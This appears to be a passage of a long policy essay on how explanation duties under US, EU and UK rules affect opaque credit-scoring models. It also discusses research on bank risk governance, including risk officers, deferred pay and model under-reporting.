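Under either model, paying down the card would have been enough to get the loan. On the scorecard, removing only the missed payment would have left the applicant with a score of 540, and the lender would still have refused the loan. So a lender with a readable scorecard can follow an approved method and still put the less useful reason first. The scorecard's advantage is that a clerk who gets a phone call about the letter can work out the right answer in a minute.

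With two factors, the lender would probably list both, and their order would hardly matter. The order matters more when a model has hundreds of inputs and the letter has room for four. Suppose the trees use seven slightly different measures of card balance, and the attribution gives each 0.5 points. The missed payment now ranks first with 2.5 points, although the balance measures together still account for 3.5. Someone at the lender has to decide which inputs to group, and that decision can determine what the applicant reads.

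The bureau also accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes. The approved methods can disagree with each other, so it is hard to tell whether an attribution qualifies.

### Which US guidance still stands

For three years the bureau took a fairly strict view of this. O'Shaughnessy describes Circular 2022-03, from May 2022, in which the bureau warned lenders that complicated technology did not excuse them from giving reasons. In a footnote, it added that explanations based on approximate models might not be accurate enough. A second circular, 2023-03, dealt with the checklist of reasons on the bureau's sample forms. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) reports the bureau's position that lenders using AI often could not rely on that checklist.

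The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed on its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. In April 2026 it published a rule amending Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of them to the notice.

| Rule or guidance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duty to give specific, accurate reasons | In force |
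| Official interpretation, with the two scorecard methods | In force |
| Sample notices | In force |
| Circular 2022-03, on complex algorithms | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| Circular 2023-03, on checklists | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| 2022 opinion applying the Act to people who already have credit | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| "Effects test" for unintended discrimination | Removed from Regulation B in July 2026 |

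The circulars only interpreted an existing duty, so a lender that sends out inaccurate reasons still breaks the law. The bureau said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that it would not rely on the documents in the meantime, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. NCLC (2025), a guide from the National Consumer Law Center, explains how consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. A lender that bases its notices on attributions therefore faces less risk of federal enforcement than it did in 2024, but about the same risk of a lawsuit from a well-advised applicant.

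The loss of the effects test may matter more, because a lender that finds "card balance" is the top reason for thousands of refusals now has less reason to check whom that factor excludes. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that private plaintiffs may still try claims of unintended discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself, and advises lenders to keep testing for it.

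Some states are adding duties of their own. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), Colorado will require banks from 1 January 2027 to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). Seeing the data would let our applicant spot a wrongly recorded card balance without any explanation of the model, but it would not help if the data were right and the model had learned something false from past loans.

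### Europe's right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a fully automated decision with serious consequences for them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A credit bureau can therefore owe people an explanation even when the lender is the one that refuses them credit.

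The Court described what that explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. A complicated formula would not be enough because it would not be intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data about her would have led to a different result.

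Our applicant would do better under this approach than with an American notice. The lender could tell them that it would have approved the loan if the card balance had been below 80 percent of the limit. But the lender can find this out just by rerunning its model with a different balance, which is as easy with boosted trees as with a scorecard. The ruling therefore improves the explanation without giving the lender much reason to change the model. When a model has hundreds of inputs, many changes could reverse a refusal, and the lender will usually choose which one to mention.

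The Court also ruled that a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that normally denied customers' requests when the answer would reveal a trade secret.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a more specific right. If a credit check involved automated processing, the borrower can ask a person at the lender for a clear explanation, give their own view and request a review. This right applies to some decisions that a human formally makes, which the data protection rules may not cover.

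The EU's AI Act goes further into how companies build and run their systems. It treats several uses as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring, and pricing life and health insurance. Developers will have to design these systems to keep logs and to let the companies using them interpret the output. Those companies will have to assign competent people to oversee the systems. The Act doesn't ban opaque models. A lender could satisfy much of it with a well-documented neural network and a good set of attributions, depending on how strictly regulators read "interpret".

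These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for the uses just mentioned. A high-risk system already on the market when they take effect is normally exempt unless its design changes significantly. This gives a lender a reason to leave an old model unchanged even if no one understands it.

The Act also gives people a right to have the deployer explain the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one, so it may add little for refused borrowers. Its start date appears to have stayed at August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems have been delayed, so it is doubtful that anyone can use it yet.

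### Have the duties changed the models?

The best evidence that explanation duties have produced understandable models comes from American credit scoring, where lenders have had to explain credit refusals for half a century. O'Shaughnessy concludes that the notice rules made lenders more cautious about algorithms, may have led them to favour interpretable models for key decisions, and created a market for tools built to satisfy Regulation B. An officer of one lender argued that the rules force developers to ask, as they choose variables, "are you comfortable telling the world that this is what you're relying on?" A developer may therefore drop a variable that predicts well but would look absurd in a letter to an applicant.

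The duty has also changed some opaque models without making them interpretable. Equifax, one of the large American credit bureaus, developed a neural network in which each input can push the score in only one direction. In an unrestricted network, paying down a card might raise one person's score and lower another's, so "card balance" as a stated reason could mean that the balance was too high or too low. Under Equifax's restriction, it always means the same thing. Nobody can follow the whole network from inputs to output, but the restriction makes it easier to understand because staff can rule out one kind of strange behaviour in advance. Equifax might not have sought this improvement if lenders didn't have to give applicants reasons.

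Insurance shows what can happen when a company has to explain the model itself. In many US states, insurers have to file the formula behind their car or home insurance prices with a regulator, who can object to it. They have mostly filed generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, because a regulator can read them as a table of multipliers. Actuaries often use boosted trees to find ideas for the formula. If the trees show that young drivers of powerful cars are especially risky, the actuary can add that combination as a separate line. Habit and old pricing software also favour linear models, so the filing rules don't fully explain their use.

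There is also good evidence that companies can meet these duties while their models become more opaque. The banks that lend through Upstart owe refused applicants the same notice as any other lender. Upstart already used some neural networks while the strict circulars were in force. Its newer Model 22 uses them throughout, and software can still produce up to four reasons for each refusal.

A letter to the applicant doesn't make anyone at the lender learn anything. The software fills in the reasons, the compliance team checks that the wording is legal, and the modelling team may never see them. In Chan's experiment, participants with a repayment bonus often declined even a free explanation. Regulation B doesn't require lenders to track how often they give each reason, but they could learn more by doing so. If "age of automobile" jumped from 2 percent of refusals to 15 percent in a month,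 the lender should investigate, and it might find a broken data feed.

The effect of an explanation duty seems to depend on who receives the explanation and what they can do with it. An insurance regulator can reject a pricing formula, so insurers have a reason to file one that the regulator can understand. A rejected loan applicant can correct an error or apply elsewhere, but can't make the lender change its model.

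### Explaining the model to a regulator

*Unpacking the Black Box* asks what a regulator should demand if it can understand only a small part of a lender's model. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess treat this as a game in which the regulator moves first. The lender wants the most accurate predictions, while the regulator also cares about something else, such as equal treatment of racial groups. The regulator can ban every model too complicated to understand in full, or allow complex models and set limits on a simple description of them.

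In the paper's hiring example, a manager scores applicants using college degrees and employment gaps, and the company can inspect the score's treatment of only one of these. Inspecting degrees reveals the most about how the score works on average. But if women have more employment gaps and the company is worried about unfairness to them, it should inspect gaps instead. The paper calls an explanation chosen this way "targeted", and one meant to capture as much of the model's overall behaviour as possible "agnostic".

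The mathematics shows when a ban is the better choice. Let f_L be the lender's ideal model, f_R the regulator's ideal model and x_S the few inputs the regulator can inspect, with weights b. Allowing complex models is better for the regulator when

min E[(f_L(x) − f_R(x) − b·x_S)²] < min E[(f_R(x) − b·x_S)²]

Each side of the inequality is the average squared error that remains after choosing the best few inputs and weights for a simple formula. The left side is the error when the formula approximates the disagreement between lender and regulator, and the right side is the error when it approximates the regulator's own ideal model. If the lender and regulator disagree about one or two things and good prediction needs hundreds of inputs, the regulator should allow the complex model and police the disagreement. Banning complex models makes sense if the disagreement is large and complicated,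 or if a simple model predicts nearly as well.

A hospital and its software vendor may agree on each patient's true risk and differ only in which patients they care about most. A flexible model can be right for every kind of patient, so it suits them both and leaves no conflict to police. Requiring the vendor to use only a few inputs forces it to choose whose errors to reduce, and the hospital may disagree with that choice.

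The paper tests this by predicting who would default within two years, using about 300,000 credit files of Americans who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex models were boosted trees with 518 inputs, and the simple ones were linear regressions with five. In the restricted versions, the regulator regressed the lender's predictions on five inputs and dictated the weights. For example, the lender's preferred model raised a person's predicted risk of default by about 2.6 percentage points for every extra 10 percent of their accounts that had ever been overdue, but the regulator's agnostic limit allowed only 1.4.

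The table assumes the lender approves anyone with at least an 85 percent predicted chance of repaying. The gap is the approval rate for the white majority minus the rate for minorities, with group membership estimated from names and addresses.

| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's boosted trees, no limits | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Lender's simple model | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
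| Regulator's preferred simple model | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Boosted trees with agnostic limits | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees with targeted limits | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

Targeted limits almost closed the gap and raised the error by about 10 percent. The lender's simple model raised the error by 18 percent and left a larger gap. On these figures, both sides should prefer targeted limits to a ban.

A second test gives weaker support. In this test, the regulator worried about a recession in which 50,000 recently rejected applicants would all default. Under targeted limits, the complex model's error in the recession was 0.156, against 0.196 for the lender's simple model, but agnostic limits did almost as well as targeted ones. The paper presents the limits as an improvement for both sides, which is true if the alternative is a simple model designed by the regulator. But a lender that could choose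 its own simple model would prefer the ban, because its error, weighted 80 percent towards normal times as the paper assumes, would be about 0.123, compared with 0.131 under the targeted limits.

Two of the paper's assumptions also favour complex models. The first is that the simple alternative is a crude regression on five inputs, when an explainable boosting machine using all 518 might have performed much closer to the trees. Rudin's proposed mandate would in any case apply only where an interpretable model performs equally well. The second is that the regulator knows how the data behave and what its own ideal model would look like, which few real regulators do. Even so, the paper is persuasive that a regulator who asks which inputs most affect the model's predictions on average can get an honest answer that misses the problem. But the regulator has to want to find that problem, and in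 July 2026 the federal consumer bureau gave up the test for unintended discrimination on which the paper's first example depends.

### Can explanations leave customers worse off?

*Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) uses an economic model to suggest that explanation duties can leave consumers worse off, even when explanations cost nothing to produce. Two firms sell a product that relies on AI, such as a loan. Each firm chooses how to explain its decisions, then the product's quality, and then its price. Customers differ in how much they care about quality and in what they want from an explanation. A policymaker sets a level of explanation, from none to full, and decides whether firms must provide it or may choose to.

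Mandatory explanations often made society better off in this model. But requiring full explanations could leave both firms and customers worse off than requiring partial ones, and sometimes a voluntary standard worked as well as a mandate. This is because two firms can avoid a price war if one explains a lot and the other little, since they then appeal to different customers. A mandate that makes both explain equally removes one of the ways they can differ. Explanations also make the product more valuable to customers, so firms can charge more.

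The model leaves out the cost of explanations, the copying of secrets and attempts to game the system, so none of these drives the result. It also assumes that people compare firms' explanations before they buy. People might do this when choosing an investment adviser, but hardly anyone chooses a lender by how well it explains refusals. The model is a good argument against assuming that more explanation is always better, but it is weak evidence against adverse action notices because it does not measure their main benefits, such as catching errors and discouraging discrimination.

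*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) raises a different worry, that post hoc explanations move blame away from the people who designed the system. The argument starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that to blame someone is to respond to the reasons they acted on. An algorithm that appears to give reasons can seem to act on them, and so can seem open to blame. The paper cites experiments in which people blamed algorithms for harm, but it doesn't claim that an explanation is enough to cause this.

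Explanations can also shift responsibility onto the people the algorithm makes decisions about. A letter that gives "missed payment" and "card balance" as reasons implies that the applicant caused the refusal and could have prevented it. The applicant did miss the payment, but someone at the lender decided that a balance of 81 percent should take off 60 points, and the letter doesn't mention that decision. Lima and colleagues think designers could exploit this false sense of control, since they also choose what the explanation includes. The customer is then exposed to blame in a way that protects the designers, as the operator is in Elish's moral crumple zone.

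This part of their case is hypothetical, and it has to be weighed against giving applicants no reasons at all. An applicant who has never missed a payment has grounds for a complaint if the lender cites "missed payment", but can't blame the lender for anything in particular if it gives no reason. Lima and colleagues do not want to abolish explanations. They recommend binding rules and interpretable models, which would keep attention on the designers' choices. A lender could also state its own choices in its letters, such as treating balances above 80 percent of the limit as a warning sign.

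### When is secrecy self-serving?

Companies often refuse to say more because applicants would game the system or competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose a way to tell when these reasons are sincere. They regard companies that make important decisions about people as acting partly on the public's behalf, and expect them to use secrecy to hide choices that serve only themselves. Their test goes roughly like this:

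1. The company discloses how often its system is wrong, in which direction, and for which groups of people. This gives away no formula and nothing an applicant could exploit.
2. A regulator or court looks for warning signs, such as large differences between groups or errors that fall mostly on one side.
3. If it finds them, it presumes that the company should disclose more, and the company has to justify the pattern or its secrecy.
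4. Any further disclosure depends on the audience. An auditor might see the training data and main design choices, while applicants see less.

They take gaming seriously only when applicants can, without too much trouble or expense, change something the model uses in a way that improves their score without making them more likely to repay. Nobody can game a missed payment that is already on file. Our applicant could game the card balance by borrowing from a cousin for a week to pay it down. Paying it off from savings would not be gaming, because it reduces their total debt, and the lender should be glad to encourage it.

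The case for trade secrets is stronger. A company like Upstart spends years developing a model, and a competitor who could copy it for free could charge less. If companies expected that, fewer would invest in better models, and some borrowers whom only a better model would approve would be denied loans. Cofone and Strandburg accept this argument for products that companies develop at their own expense and sell in a competitive market. They find it weak when a government pays for a custom system, since the contract already covers the cost of development.

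They also point out that trade secrets normally lose their protection over time, because a competitor may lawfully reverse-engineer a product or come up with the same idea independently. A lender's model runs on the lender's own computers and outsiders see only its decisions, so it may be nearly impossible to reverse-engineer. The company then gets longer protection than the law was designed to give. Being first to market, or holding a patent or copyright, may already protect its investment well enough.

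The test is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to understand the model. But the presumption has to be rebuttable, since errors can fall mostly on one side for innocent reasons. Suppose a default costs a lender $5,000 and a repaid loan earns it $500. The lender does better refusing nine good borrowers than accepting one who defaults, so it will make many more wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals without hiding anything.

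A harder problem is that a lender doesn't know how many of its refusals were wrong. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse and accepting the extra defaults. If it made 1,000 such loans and 30 percent defaulted, the experiment would cost the invented lender $1.15 million, more than twice the price of its safety study. Unless a regulator requires something similar, a lender can truthfully answer the most important question in the test by saying it doesn't know.

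## Which internal structures have been shown to change behaviour?

When a regulator asks a lender how many good applicants it turned away, only people inside the lender can find out. Companies and their regulators have tried to make someone inside responsible for such questions through powerful risk officers, named senior managers, delayed bonuses, internal auditors and rules for buying software. These measures work only if someone has a reason to object to a bad model, the skill to see what is wrong with it and the power to stop the company from using it. US regulators set similar requirements for "effective challenge".

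Hardly any research measures how well companies understand their models. Economists have studied how much risk banks take and how honestly they report it, because share prices, loan records and regulatory filings provide data on both. Banks don't publish how well their staff understand their models. The best evidence is therefore about risk-taking and reporting, and applying it to opaque models requires a further inference.

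### Banks with powerful risk officers

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78 percent of the US banking system's assets in 2007. They used the companies' filings for 1994 to 2009 to build an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. Most of the index concerns the chief risk officer, who oversees risk across the company.

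| Part of the index | How common it was | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer | 81% of cases | Power |
| The risk officer ranks as an executive | 40% of cases | Power |
| The risk officer is among the five best-paid executives | 21% of cases | Power |
| The risk officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's | 31% on average | Power |
| An independent director on the risk committee has worked in finance | 31% of cases | Skill |
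| The risk committee meets more often than average | 44% of cases | Attention |

Each observation is one bank in one year. Ellul and Yerramilli set the weights of the index's six measures with a statistical method that looks for what the measures have in common, so they did not have to decide which mattered most. The index includes little about skill and nothing about whether the risk officer gained or lost by objecting.

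*Tail risk* is the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Across the sample, it was 4.7 percent. When the index was one standard deviation higher, tail risk the next year was 5 to 13 percent lower, depending on the method. That corresponds to an average fall of about 4.1 to 4.4 percent on those days, instead of 4.7 percent.

Banks with stronger risk management in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Outside the crisis, they were still more profitable, but their shares did no better than other banks'. A bank that strengthens its risk management in a good year therefore has little reason to expect higher share returns.

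Appointing a risk officer did not alone protect a bank. Forty percent of the banks had one in 1994, and all of them did by 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite earlier research that found mortgage lenders had fewer defaults where the risk manager earned a larger share of the top executives' pay.

### Did the risk officers make the banks safer?

Cautious banks may take fewer risks and also hire stronger risk officers, so the officers may not have caused the lower risk. Conversely, a bank that plans to take more risk may hire a stronger officer to control it, which would hide part of the officer's effect.

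Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this problem in several ways. They compared each bank with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between banks such as a cautious culture, and still found lower tail risk after the index rose. They also found that the banks hit hardest by Russia's 1998 financial crisis did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks did afterwards, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change, even after a bad loss.

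A bank might still become more cautious for some other reason, and both cut its risks and promote its risk officer as a result. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore needed something that would change a bank's risk management without otherwise affecting its risk. They used the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size. This predicted the strength of a bank's own risk management in later years, and banks with a higher predicted index had lower tail risk.

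Banks of similar size often move into the same businesses, and a 1999 law had just let them expand into new ones. If those moves changed their risks directly, the change would show up in this test as an effect of risk officers. The peers' rises were also only a moderately good predictor in the test covering 2001 to 2010, scoring 9.2 on a measure for which economists often want at least 10.

Ellul and Yerramilli think both explanations are partly true and hard to separate. Their evidence makes it likely that strong risk management prevents some large losses, but doesn't show how many. A company probably can't get the benefit just by paying its risk officer more, because when Ellul and Yerramilli tested the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight separately, neither reproduced all the results of the full index.

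### Models that save the bank money

Ellul and Yerramilli's risk officers were protecting the bank from losses. Three other studies look at errors that help the bank.

Banks must fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, and riskier loans need more of it. Under the international Basel II rules, large banks can use their own models to estimate a loan's risk. Capital is expensive to raise, and a model that underestimates the risk lets the bank operate with less of it.

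*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested whether this affected the estimates, using loan records from Germany, where the rules took effect in 2007. Supervisors approved each bank's models one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's capital depended on its own estimates for some loans but not for others.

Sometimes two such banks lent to the same company. Both had to estimate the chance that it would default within a year, but a low estimate saved capital for only one of them. That bank's estimate was typically 22 to 29 percent lower, or 0.71 to 0.78 percent if the other bank's was 1 percent.

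The banks charged similar or higher interest on these loans, so they seem to have known that the loans were riskier than they reported. If regulators had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, the capital required for these loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76 percent, higher.

Behn and colleagues found no sign that banks lowered their risk estimates for existing borrowers when the rules changed. The underestimation was worse for loans made after the change, and under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. Supervisors had approved all of the models, and the pattern looks more like drift that nobody had much reason to correct than like forgery.

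Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, found something similar in trading, using 497 quarterly reports from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. Each bank reported its value at risk, here the most it should lose on 99 days out of 100. If the bank's model is accurate, losses should exceed that figure on an average of about 0.63 days per quarter of 63 trading days, however cautiously the bank trades.

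The average was 0.54 breaches a quarter overall, but it rose from 0.09 before the crisis to 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. In the quarter after a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches. Its reported risk therefore became less reliable when it had less capital to absorb losses.

Begley and colleagues used a step in the regulators' penalties to test whether weak banks simply had worse models in the crisis. A bank with four breaches in a year avoids extra scrutiny and a higher capital requirement, but a fifth breach brings both. A bank with four breaches has a strong reason to be careful, while a bank with five already faces much of the penalty. Banks just past the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just short of it. Banks with a fifth breach may also have slightly worse models, but that could hardly explain so large a difference.

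In the United States, Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates of fifteen banks that held shares in the same large loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower chances of default for the same borrowers, and the difference could reach one percentage point across a portfolio. Plosser and Santos calculated that this could change a typical loan's risk-weighted value, which determines how much capital the bank must hold against it, by 33 percent, though the paper's slides give 20 percent as the largest reduction.

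Plosser and Santos found that these banks' interest rates followed their estimates less closely than other banks' rates did, which suggests that the banks were not just sincerely optimistic. The bias was also concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less.

### Whose interests does a risk officer protect?

Large banks have validators, auditors and supervisors, some of whom surely had the skill to notice that estimates were too low. But few people inside the bank had a reason to object, because the error saved their employer money.

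A strong risk officer can make a bank safer even while its models still understate risk. In the lending example, the highest acceptable yearly chance of failure was 40 percent for the team lead, 8 percent for the firm and 2.7 percent once customers' losses were counted. The officer's job is to protect the firm, so a strong one can move the decision from the lead's limit towards the firm's. Lowering the limit from 8 percent to 2.7 would cost the firm money, so it usually takes outside pressure.

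Banks understated risk most where outsiders had the most trouble checking, under the German rules that left most to the bank and in American loans to private companies. None of the three studies shows that anyone failed to understand a model, but an opaque model probably gives a bank more room to understate risk. A bank can also do this with an interpretable model such as a scorecard, for instance by fitting it to loans from unusually good years. Outsiders could discover that more easily, but the bank would still be tempted to do it.

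### Named senior managers

Britain has tried to give one identifiable person a reason to object. In 2013 a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or blaming collective decisions. Since March 2016, banks have had to tell regulators in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. If a bank breaks the rules, regulators can fine the manager in charge of that area for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the requirement before it took effect.

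A written duty makes ignorance a weaker excuse, because the regulator can ask what a competent manager would have found out. Its effect depends on the penalty. Suppose a senior manager at the invented lender gets 1 percent of the opaque model's extra profit, or $40,000 a year, and has a 50 percent chance of taking the blame if the model fails.

| What the manager would lose | Expected yearly result without the study | Expected yearly result with the study | Best choice for the manager |
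|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | +$38,000 | +$34,000 | Opaque model, no study |
| $2 million | $0 | +$15,000 | Opaque model with the study |
| $5 million | −$60,000 | −$15,000 | Interpretable model |

With a $2 million penalty, the manager wants what is best for the firm and its customers combined. If the penalty is much smaller, the study isn't worth the $5,000 it takes from the manager's bonus, and if it is much larger, the manager gives up a model worth having.

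Fines have been rare and mostly small. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system built and run by Sabis, a company owned by TSB's Spanish parent. The move left many customers unable to use their accounts, and regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not made sure TSB got enough assurance that Sabis was ready.

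Abarca had the authority to ask Sabis harder questions, and the regime was already in force, which shows that the prospect of a fine doesn't ensure that a manager will ask them. Damage to a manager's career may be a stronger deterrent than the fine. The case also shows that regulators will hold a manager responsible for a supplier's system, which matters to anyone who buys an opaque model.

There is little independent evidence on whether the regime has changed behaviour. When the PRA evaluated it in 2020, a large majority of firms said it had a positive effect. But firms have good reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and the evaluation did not compare them with similar banks without the rules. In July 2025 the government proposed halving the regime's administrative burden.

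### The Bank of England's model principles

The PRA has applied the same idea to models. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, covers banks allowed to use their own models to calculate capital. These banks face the temptation that Behn and colleagues described. The statement's five principles cover listing and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and limiting the damage when a model has weaknesses.

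Under SS1/23, each bank should make a named senior manager responsible for its whole system of managing model risk, so a validator whose warning is not acted on has a specific person to take it to. Banks should also rank models by how much depends on them and how complex they are, and can count poor interpretability as part of complexity. An opaque model should therefore get closer attention, as under the old American guidance.

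The statement gives one person a reason to object and the power to act, but not the skill to assess the models. A former banker responsible for hundreds of models will depend on what validators report. No one seems to have published a measurement yet of whether SS1/23 has made banks' models more accurate or easier to understand.

British regulators have so far relied on these general rules for AI. In September 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, said it did not plan extra AI rules. Late that year, banks and insurers told the PRA that they saw no immediate need for extra rules either, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). In similar meetings, chief risk officers discussed how to apply the model principles, including explainability.

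In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee said that the regulators and the Treasury were exposing the public and the financial system to "potentially serious harm", as quoted in Professional Adviser's *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets*. The committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year who in a firm should answer for harm caused by AI. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, replied for the Bank in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* and rejected the committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see".

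In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn partly from its supervision of firms. According to a media alert reproduced in Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026), the FCA found weak oversight, gaps in monitoring and unclear accountability. The last finding is disappointing ten years after Britain began requiring banks to name who is responsible for what, though the FCA also supervises many firms that joined the regime later.

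### Deferred pay and clawbacks

Delayed bonuses could give the team lead a reason to want the $500,000 study. The firm would hold back each bonus and cancel all unpaid ones if the model fails. Without this delay, the study would reduce the lead's bonus by more than the reduction in expected blame is worth to the lead.

If the company holds back three years of bonuses, the lead expects $156,000 a year without the study and $154,500 with it, so skipping the study still pays slightly better. If it holds back five years, the lead expects $140,000 without the study and $147,500 with it, and so wants the study. The deferral has to be long enough for a failure to cost the lead more than the study does.

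British banking rules have come closer to this than most. Since 2015, banks have had to be able to reclaim bonuses from important risk-takers for at least seven years after awarding them, and a serious failure of risk management can be grounds for doing so. That is much broader than the American stock exchanges' rule on corrected accounts. In October 2025, British regulators shortened how long the most senior bankers must wait for deferred bonuses.

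An experiment published in 2015 by Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper comes closer than most research to measuring whether pay makes people look carefully. They had Indian loan officers assess real past loan applications under different pay schemes. Officers who earned money for good loans and lost it for bad ones screened applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions. The effect was weaker when the officers had to wait three months for the money.

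The arithmetic above leaves out the fact that people value a distant bonus less than an immediate one. A deferred bonus may therefore do less to motivate the careful work it is meant to reward. The firm could pay a larger bonus to compensate the lead for waiting, but shareholders would pay the difference.

Clawbacks can also lead managers to raise reported profits by other means. In a 2015 study of American companies, Lilian Chan and colleagues found that those adopting clawbacks relied less on accounting choices to improve their reported profits and more on business decisions, such as cutting spending on research. A manager might cut a study of an opaque model to meet a profit target, and a clawback that applies only to false accounts would not discourage this.

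Boards also tend to use clawbacks only after the damage has become public. In April 2017, Wells Fargo's board took back $75 million from two former executives after employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without customers' permission. The bank had already dismissed about 5,300 employees over the practice.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors have more reason to object than most employees because they normally report to a committee of the board, and the head of lending does not set their pay. But they usually can't stop a launch themselves, and many are generalists who would struggle to find a fault in a complex model, as AXA's auditors did with Barr Rosenberg's code.

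Internal audits may also find problems late. JPMorgan's internal auditors criticised the controls in its chief investment office on 30 March 2012, after the London Whale had built his positions.

Research suggests that skill and independence both matter in internal audit. In a 2015 paper using confidential survey data, Matthew Ege found less misconduct by managers in companies with better internal audit, even after allowing for the quality of their boards and outside auditors. The internal auditors' competence seemed to matter. In the same year, Margaret Christ and colleagues reported that companies that used internal audit as a training post for future managers had less reliable accounts. One likely reason is that auditors are reluctant to criticise managers they hope to work for soon.

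Both papers concern misconduct and accounting, where an auditor can compare what happened with a written rule. An auditor can similarly check whether a bank validated its boosted trees and recorded the results. But only someone who could have done the validation can tell whether the validators understood the trees.

### Rules for buying models

A company that buys its model has the most influence over the vendor before it signs. The hypothetical lender pays $500,000 a year, the same amount the study costs, so a vendor that would lose even one such customer by refusing to fund the study has as much reason to pay for it as to refuse. Once the lender has connected the model to its systems and trained its staff, its threat to leave is much less believable.

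Under SS1/23, a bank should hold vendors' models to the same standards as its own and check how those models perform in its business. The bank's purchasing department could turn this into conditions of sale, such as access to test results, notice of every update and the right to have an outside expert examine the model. The vendor could still protect its trade secrets by limiting who sees them.

There is hardly any evidence on how well such conditions work, and the closest comes from local government. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities and found that some AI tools never went through the usual purchasing process, for instance because they were cheap or free. A company's purchasing rules could similarly miss an AI feature that arrives in an update to software it already uses,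 because nobody there thinks of it as a purchase.

The rule also doesn't give anyone the skill to understand what the vendor discloses. A lender can meet its own requirement by receiving and filing 200 pages of test results without learning anything about the model.

### What financial firms say they understand

For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the FCA asked firms how well they understood the AI they used. Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) reports that 46 percent said they understood it only partially and 34 percent said they understood it completely. Firms attributed the gap largely to their use of models from other companies.

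Tech Monitor reported that 84 percent of those firms already had a person or team accountable for overseeing AI. Executives were accountable in 72 percent of firms, and developers and data teams in 64 percent. These figures add up to 136 percent, so at least a third of firms held both groups accountable. Each group can then blame the other, though sharing accountability may be a sensible division of work.

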